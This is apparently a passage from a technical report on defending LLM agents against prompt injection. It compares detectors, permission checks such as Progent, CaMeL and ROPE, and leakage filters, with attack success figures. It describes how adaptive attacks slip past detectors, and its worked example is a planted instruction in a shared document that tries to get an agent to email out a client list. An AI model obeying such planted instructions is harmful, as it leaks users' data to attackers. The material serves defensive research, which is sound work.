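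A fair comparison keeps the total false-positive rate constant. To stay at 1% overall, each of two detectors might have to use a stricter threshold that allows only 0.5%. If this raised each one's miss rate from 5% to 8%, both would miss 0.64% of attacks, assuming independent errors. The attacker's chance of success within 64 tries would then be 34% instead of 15%. That is still far below the 96% for a single detector, so a second detector can be worth adding if its errors differ from the first's.

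### Giving the attacker less feedback

An attacker who revises an injection needs to know which version works better. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who know everything about a model, those who receive its scores and those who see only its output. A firewall's operator can try to limit attackers to seeing only the output, or reduce how often they get any feedback.

| Measure | What it takes away | What the attacker can still use |
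|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores | How close a text came to passing | Whether the attack worked, and scores from a downloaded copy of the detector |
| Limiting tries | Repeated tests from one account | Other accounts, a practice system, and content that many agents read |
| Watching for near-misses | Slow probing just below the threshold | New sources, and texts that score far below the threshold |
| Fast retraining | Some wordings that used to work | Success or failure against the new detector |

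Hiding scores or block notices doesn't stop AutoDojo, because it needs only a count of successful attacks, which the firewall often can't hide.

Limiting the number of tries works best against direct injection, where the attacker has to submit each prompt. With indirect injection, the attacker may make no requests to the firewall, and one planted text can produce many results if many agents read it.

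The near-miss tracker in prompt-shield watches for texts that score just below the threshold. For each source, it keeps a running average in which recent texts count more:

new average = *w* × *n* + (1 − *w*) × old average

Here *n* is 1 for a near-miss and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight of the latest text. If *w* were 0.1, four near-misses in a row would raise the average from 0 to 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. Once the average passes 0.3 and the tracker has seen enough texts, it lowers the threshold for that source until the near-misses stop for a while.

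Munirathinam tested the tracker with a threshold of 0.7. Ten texts from one source scored 0.65 and passed. The eleventh scored 0.63, but the tracker had lowered the threshold by then, so the firewall blocked it. A text with the same score from another source passed. This shows that the software works as designed, but an attacker could avoid the lower threshold by changing accounts. The tracker would also miss many attacks because those that get past a detector often score close to zero, as Biswas found with ProtectAI and Prompt Guard 2. A security engineer who often writes about injections, however, could trigger the lower threshold without doing anything wrong.

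Retraining makes some old attacks useless, but the defender first has to notice an attack to train on. The retrained detector also still has the problem of the fixed list, though the list is slightly longer. Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo to test each new text against the live defence, so an attacker can repeat the search after any update and can even start from attacks that worked on the old detector.

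### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much work an attack takes, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way cryptography is. That is a sensible standard for a claim that a detector is secure, but an organisation may also want to know which attackers will give up before breaking it.

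If each try independently succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, an attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average and spends *c*/*p*. At $1 a try, reducing *p* from 5% to 0.25% raises the average cost from $20 to $400. This would deter someone who expects to gain $100 from the attack, but not someone who expects $10,000. The defender also gets more false alarms and unfinished tasks, so the same change may be worthwhile for a shop's chatbot but inadequate for a bank's payment agent.

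The attacker can also reuse a successful text. If 1,000 companies run the same detector in front of similar agents, a $400 search costs 40 cents per target. Raising the cost of a search therefore works better when companies' detectors differ, because a text that passes one may fail at another. Detectors may differ, for example, because each company trains its own on its own traffic.

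## What can a firewall do about the injections it misses?

A missed injection does no harm until the model acts on it. For an attacker to steal data, the model has to find it, put it into a message or link, and send it somewhere the attacker can read. A firewall can interrupt any of these steps without recognising the injection.

### Checking what goes out

The leakage filter already recognises card numbers, account numbers and passwords in prompts. The easiest step is for the company to apply the same rules to the model's replies, the links in them and the arguments of tool calls. Links matter because one can contain a client's account number, and opening it sends that number to the website's owner.

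The rules need to account for where the output is going. A claims handler's assistant should be able to show her a customer's phone number, so a filter that removes phone numbers from every reply would make the assistant useless for that task. The same number in an email to a stranger is probably a leak.

This check fails when the data no longer looks like the original. The Luhn test detects a card number written in digits, but not one the model has spelled out in words. A sentence saying a client is close to bankruptcy may share no words with the client's file.

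Data can also leak without appearing in any message. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) describes an attacker who asks an assistant to clean up a list of real and invented records. The assistant declines to delete some of them, which reveals that they are real. In another attack, the request arrives through one channel and the data leaves through a different one, so a check on either channel alone covers only half of the exchange. Three such attacks leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items despite a defence that relied on careful instructions to the model. The older attacks that this defence was designed to resist leaked 1.9% to 3.0%.

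Their own defence, FlowSeal, labels records with their owners and checks every tool call that writes or shares something. When necessary, a separate LLM compares the proposed output with the protected records, without seeing the conversation that might have misled the assistant. FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3%. The assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences.

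Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their tests, so the result is only indirect evidence about injections. It does suggest that a leakage filter should compare meaning as well as patterns, and should check every outgoing call, even when the assistant does not request a check.

None of this helps with calls that the firewall never receives, such as an email sent from the provider's own server.

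### Restricting what two agents can exchange

A firewall can also reduce how much data the assistant could leak. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* does this for an assistant that negotiates with an outside agent, such as a travel company's booking agent.

Its data abstraction firewall sits between the assistant and the user's personal data. An LLM rewrites the data to keep only the detail the task needs, so a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". This LLM receives the data and a set of rules, but none of the outside agent's messages, so that agent can't influence the rewriting.

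The language converter handles messages coming in:

1. An LLM turns the message into a form with fixed fields, such as the price per night and the star rating.
2. Ordinary software checks every field. It removes fields that aren't on the list and rejects text where a number should be.
3. The software replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", because an attacker could hide an instruction in a hotel's name.

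The form has no field for urgency, flattery or commands. An attacker might deceive the LLM in step 1, but the text still has to fit the form in step 2.

The table shows attack success rates for GPT-5 on travel planning. Privacy attacks are attempts to extract personal data, and security attacks are attempts to change what the assistant does.

| Protection | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
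| None | 88.51% | 55.32% |
| Data abstraction | 29.33% | 30.77% |
| Language converter | 20.67% | 1.09% |
| Both | 7.77% | 3.26% |

The two firewalls protect privacy better together than alone, but the language converter provides nearly all of the security benefit. The difference between 1.09% and 3.26% is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that adding data abstraction made security worse.

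The attacks were adaptive only in that the attacker, an LLM, could change its approach during the conversation. The main experiments did not include a search for messages designed to get past the firewalls. An attacker using such a search would find it hard to get a command through a form that has no place for one. False but valid entries, such as an invented price, might work better, and the paper acknowledges that the firewall can't detect them.

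The paper also tested a simpler filter that either passes a piece of data in full or blocks it, as an ordinary leakage filter does. On a subset of the travel attacks, privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time with this filter and 5.5% with the two firewalls. Much of the data was relevant to the trip, so the simpler filter passed it with all its details. A company that builds its own assistants could copy the firewalls' approach by giving the assistants a client's region instead of the full address.

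The language converter is harder to copy because a form can hold hotel offers, but not every document an employee might want summarised. The paper also assumes that the user's own files are free of injections, so an assistant that reads shared documents needs other protection.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

An instruction to email the client list is much less dangerous if the assistant has no permission to send email. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For example, one rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice.

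Progent blocks a tool call if any rule forbids it or if no rule allows it with the given arguments. This check doesn't use an LLM, so the wording of an injection can't influence it directly.

An LLM writes the policy, though, at first from only the user's request and a list of tools. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent find that email and do nothing else. The list includes posting a summary on Slack, so the LLM has to add permissions. But an injection in another email could also lead it to add permissions.

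Progent therefore compares the old policy, *P*, with the proposed one, *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that *P* allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only when:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that works out whether a logical statement can be true, looks for such a call. Limiting Slack messages to Alice passes this test. Adding permission to send email fails it, so that change needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

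The guarantee is that the agent's permissions never grow without approval. It does not cover how an attacker might use permissions the agent already has.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% for an agent based on GPT-4o, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every new permission automatically, to simulate a careless user. The guarantee therefore had no effect in this test, and the rate stayed low because the LLM rarely wrote a policy that allowed the attack. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that tried to make the agent prefer a particular hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop them.

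Progent did worse on the more open-ended tasks in AgentDyn. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured ASRs from 1.7% to 17.1% across four models, and the agents completed at most 10% of ordinary tasks. They were comparing Progent with their own system, so an independent test would be better evidence. But a policy based on the user's request is bound to work less well when the request leaves most of the task open.

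### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. As Ma and colleagues describe it, CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and records the source of every value the program handles.

If the user asks the agent to send Alice a summary of a document, the program might have three steps: read the document, summarise it and send the summary to Alice. CaMeL sets these steps before the agent reads the document, so an injection in the document might distort the summary but can't add a step that searches the client database.

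The program can also check which data may reach which action. In a simple version, each piece of data has a list of people who may read it, and anything made from several pieces may be read only by people on all their lists. If Alice and Ben may read one file and only Ben may read another, a summary of both may go to Ben but not to Alice. The program follows the data instead of looking for matching words, so unlike a pattern-based leakage filter, it can still apply the rule when the summary rewords both files.

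*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, another system that turns a task into a program. Some jobs, such as judging whether a review is positive, still need an LLM while the program runs. For these, Baya uses an LLM that has no tools and can only return a value to the program. An injection could therefore make it misjudge a review, but not send an email.

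Because CaMeL writes the agent's program in advance, the agent can't follow instructions it discovers later. On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agents completed none of the ordinary tasks with any of the four models. It is better suited to routine work, where the company knows the steps beforehand. Shi and colleagues add that developers have to change the agent's internal design to use CaMeL, so a company can't just place it in front of an existing assistant.

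### ROPE and the origin of an argument

ROPE lets the agent change its plan but checks where important arguments came from. If the agent tries to send an email, ROPE checks whether the address came from the user or from another source the user has accepted.

Before anyone uses the system, an LLM lists the tools that can change something or send data out, and marks their sensitive arguments. People review the list, which gives each argument a default rule:

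| Rule | Accepted values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | Values in the user's request | A new password |
| SOURCED | Values in the request or from a verified source the user named | An email recipient |
| RECORD | Values in the request or in the user's own protected records | A product to order again |
| EXPLICIT | None, unless the user named the target | A repository to delete |
| FREE | Anything | The wording of an email |

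For each task, another LLM reads the user's request and adjusts the rules, for example by noting that the user named Alice as a source. This LLM never reads the documents or web pages that the agent finds, so an injection in them can't influence the rules.

Ordinary software labels everything the agent reads. An email can count as Alice's only if the email system has verified the sender. The text of a shared file normally counts as untrusted even if the user named the file, because anyone with access may have written part of it.

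Before a sensitive call, ROPE searches the accepted texts for the whole value. If the user's request contains "joann@firm.example", the agent can't use that address to justify sending an email to "ann@firm.example".

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can never reach an argument with a PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD rule. They also prove that rewording an injection can't change ROPE's decision about a given value. No detector in the earlier tests has comparable guarantees. These guarantees may not prevent every harmful action, because an injection can still persuade the agent to choose the wrong recipient when ROPE accepts two.

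The proofs also depend on the platform. Its records of who sent what must be accurate, attackers must be unable to alter the user's protected records, and the list of sensitive arguments must be complete. If the list omits an argument, ROPE doesn't check it.

The table shows results on AgentDyn with fixed attacks.

| Model | ASR without ROPE | ASR with ROPE | Ordinary tasks completed without ROPE | With ROPE | Share kept |
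|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% | 0.3% | 46.7% | 36.7% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 0.3% | 53.3% | 45.0% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% | 0.3% | 36.7% | 21.7% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 0.2% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 69% |

The figure in the paper's introduction, that ROPE keeps up to 84% of ordinary task completion, is the best of the four results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent lost about two-fifths of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

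Many of the lost tasks involved a value that appeared only in an untrusted document. In one, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill that listed the payee's account number. ROPE blocked the payment because an attacker could have put a different number there. The block is inconvenient, but a person paying an unfamiliar account might reasonably want to check the number too.

When AutoDojo adaptively revised the injections on AgentDojo, the attack success rate with ROPE rose by at most 0.4 percentage points on any of the three models tested.

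### A planted request in a shared document

Suppose an account manager at an insurance company asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's proposal in a shared folder. Someone has added a paragraph to the proposal that asks for the company's client list and gives an outside email address. The assistant can read files, search the client database and send email. An extended firewall could handle the document as follows:

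1. **Canonicalisation.** The firewall converts the document to a standard form and removes hidden characters. The planted paragraph is ordinary visible text, so it stays.
2. **Detection.** The paragraph reads like part of a business proposal. The detector gives it a low score and passes it.
3. **Provenance labels.** The software labels the manager's request as hers and the document as untrusted.
4. **Permission check.** The assistant tries to search the client database. A Progent policy based on the request would probably allow it only to read the proposal, so Progent would block the search. ROPE would allow the search, because it doesn't restrict tools that only read, but it would block an email to the planted address.
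5. **Outbound leakage check.** If the permission check fails, the leakage filter compares the email with the client database. It finds 40 clients' names and phone numbers and blocks the email.
6. **User confirmation.** If the filter isn't sure, it holds the email and shows the manager the recipient, the contents and the source of the address. She only asked for a summary, so she has a good reason to refuse.

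The leakage check matters more if the manager also asks the assistant to send the summary to the supplier. ROPE would accept the address because she chose the recipient, and it doesn't restrict the wording of the message. If the supplier planted the paragraph, the client list could go out in an email she requested, and only the leakage check and the confirmation would be left to stop it.

The order of the checks can also matter. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) tests a browser defence in which an LLM without tools inspects content before an LLM with tools may use it. Two of 80 injections in tool results succeeded. In both cases, a malicious tool name led the agent to make a call before the inspection finished. The paper recommends holding all calls until inspection is complete, and the same precaution would make sense in the example above.

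### Which steps can a proxy perform?

What a firewall can do about the injections it misses depends on where the assistant runs. If the manager uses a public chat service that fetches the proposal on its own servers, an extension or proxy may never receive the document or the email, so it can't perform most of the six steps.

A company has more options if it runs the agent on its own machines and connects it to the model and tools through a proxy. Progent can act as this proxy if the user changes the addresses of the model and tool servers so that traffic passes through it, which doesn't require changing the agent's code. But Shi and colleagues warn that this mode can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools don't pass through the proxy. Developers can cover built-in tools by adding Progent to the agent's code.

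| Step | Browser extension | Proxy | Agent's own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalisation and detection | Text the user types or pastes, and some page content | Documents that pass through it | Everything the agent reads |
| Provenance labels | Can separate typed text from page text | Can often separate the request from tool results, but may not know who wrote them | Can use verified senders and protected records |
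| Permission check | No, for tools that run elsewhere | Calls that pass through it | All calls, including built-in tools |
| Outbound leakage check | Prompts, and replies and links on the page | Replies and calls that pass through it | All outgoing data |
| User confirmation | Before the user sends a prompt or opens a link | Before it forwards a call | Before any action |

Provenance is the hardest step to add from outside. A proxy might have a record that some text came from a file tool but not of who wrote each paragraph, because the file service never passed on that information. *WebMCP-Phalanx* builds its labels into the browser and binds every tool to the party that registered it. A company that can install only an extension may not be able to do the same.

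### Mistakes in the policy

A permission check enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. Progent and ROPE both use an LLM to write or adjust their rules, and a weaker LLM can make the rules too loose.

Ma and colleagues measured this by changing the LLM that adjusts ROPE's rules. The ASR on AgentDyn was 0.3% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, which loosened 67 rules across the 60 tasks. An operator can forbid the LLM from loosening any default rule, and this reduced the ASR to zero with every LLM they tested. But with the cheaper LLMs, the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 36.7% for the usual version with Opus.

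*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent, noting that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand and that a hostile tool result might cause an automatic update to relax the rules. Progent's approval step addresses the second problem if the approver notices what is wrong with the change.

### Would the user say no?

User confirmation is useful only if the user reads the question. Shi and colleagues simulated a user who approves everything and one who carefully rejects every inappropriate change. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time with the careless user and never with the careful one. Most employees are probably in between, and the simulations don't show how often a busy person would approve a harmful request.

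Frequent confirmation prompts probably make this worse. If an employee receives 20 a day and one in 1,000 involves an attack, she will work for about 50 days before she meets one, and by then she may click "approve" out of habit.

A firewall should therefore rarely ask the user for approval. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo. The question should also include the facts that matter. "Send 40 client records to an address found in the supplier's document?" is much harder to approve without thinking than "Allow the assistant to use email?"

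Software should write this question from the actual tool call. If the assistant writes the question, an injection could make it describe the email as a routine update.

### Misleading answers

Limits on actions don't protect the manager from a false summary. The supplier's document might contain an instruction to describe the supplier's price as the lowest on the market. The assistant could follow that instruction without calling a tool, so Progent and ROPE would have nothing to block.

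Across all of ROPE's tests with fixed attacks, 51 attacks succeeded. In 23 of these, the agent's answer promoted a hotel that the attacker had chosen. Another 21 put harmful content into a message to an acceptable recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. The remaining seven used a sensitive value that the user had told the agent to take from an untrusted source.

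A firewall can guard against the phishing links by checking the address of every outgoing link and warning the user when a link came from an untrusted document. A false claim about a price is harder to guard against. The firewall could attach the relevant passage to the summary so that the manager can check the claim, but she may have asked for a summary because she didn't want to read the document.

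### The firewall as a target

To do all this, a firewall that runs as a proxy has to end the encrypted connection from the employee's computer and open another to the provider, so it handles prompts, documents, replies and passwords in readable form.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) studies this problem in routers, which pass requests from agents to model providers. Whoever controls a router can read the passwords that pass through it and change a tool call before the agent receives it. For a programming agent, one altered command could run an attacker's code on the developer's computer. An attacker who compromised a firewall could do the same.

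Xie and colleagues' solution, AEGIS, handles the readable text inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The client checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the program in the enclave before sending anything. AEGIS blocked all four classes of attack they tested and added about six milliseconds to each request.

This design would be harder to use for a firewall. AEGIS only passes text along unchanged, so the part that handles the text needs only 851 lines of code. A firewall has to inspect and sometimes change the text, so its detectors and redaction tools would also have to run in the enclave. Someone would have to check all that code, because the fingerprint shows which program is running but not whether the program is any good.

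A company can reduce the risk by limiting what the firewall collects. Filters that run in the browser, as in *Casper*, don't need to send prompts to another server for inspection. A central firewall can record which rule a message broke without storing the message. If it stores the messages, its log of blocked leaks will contain the passwords and client records the company was trying to protect.
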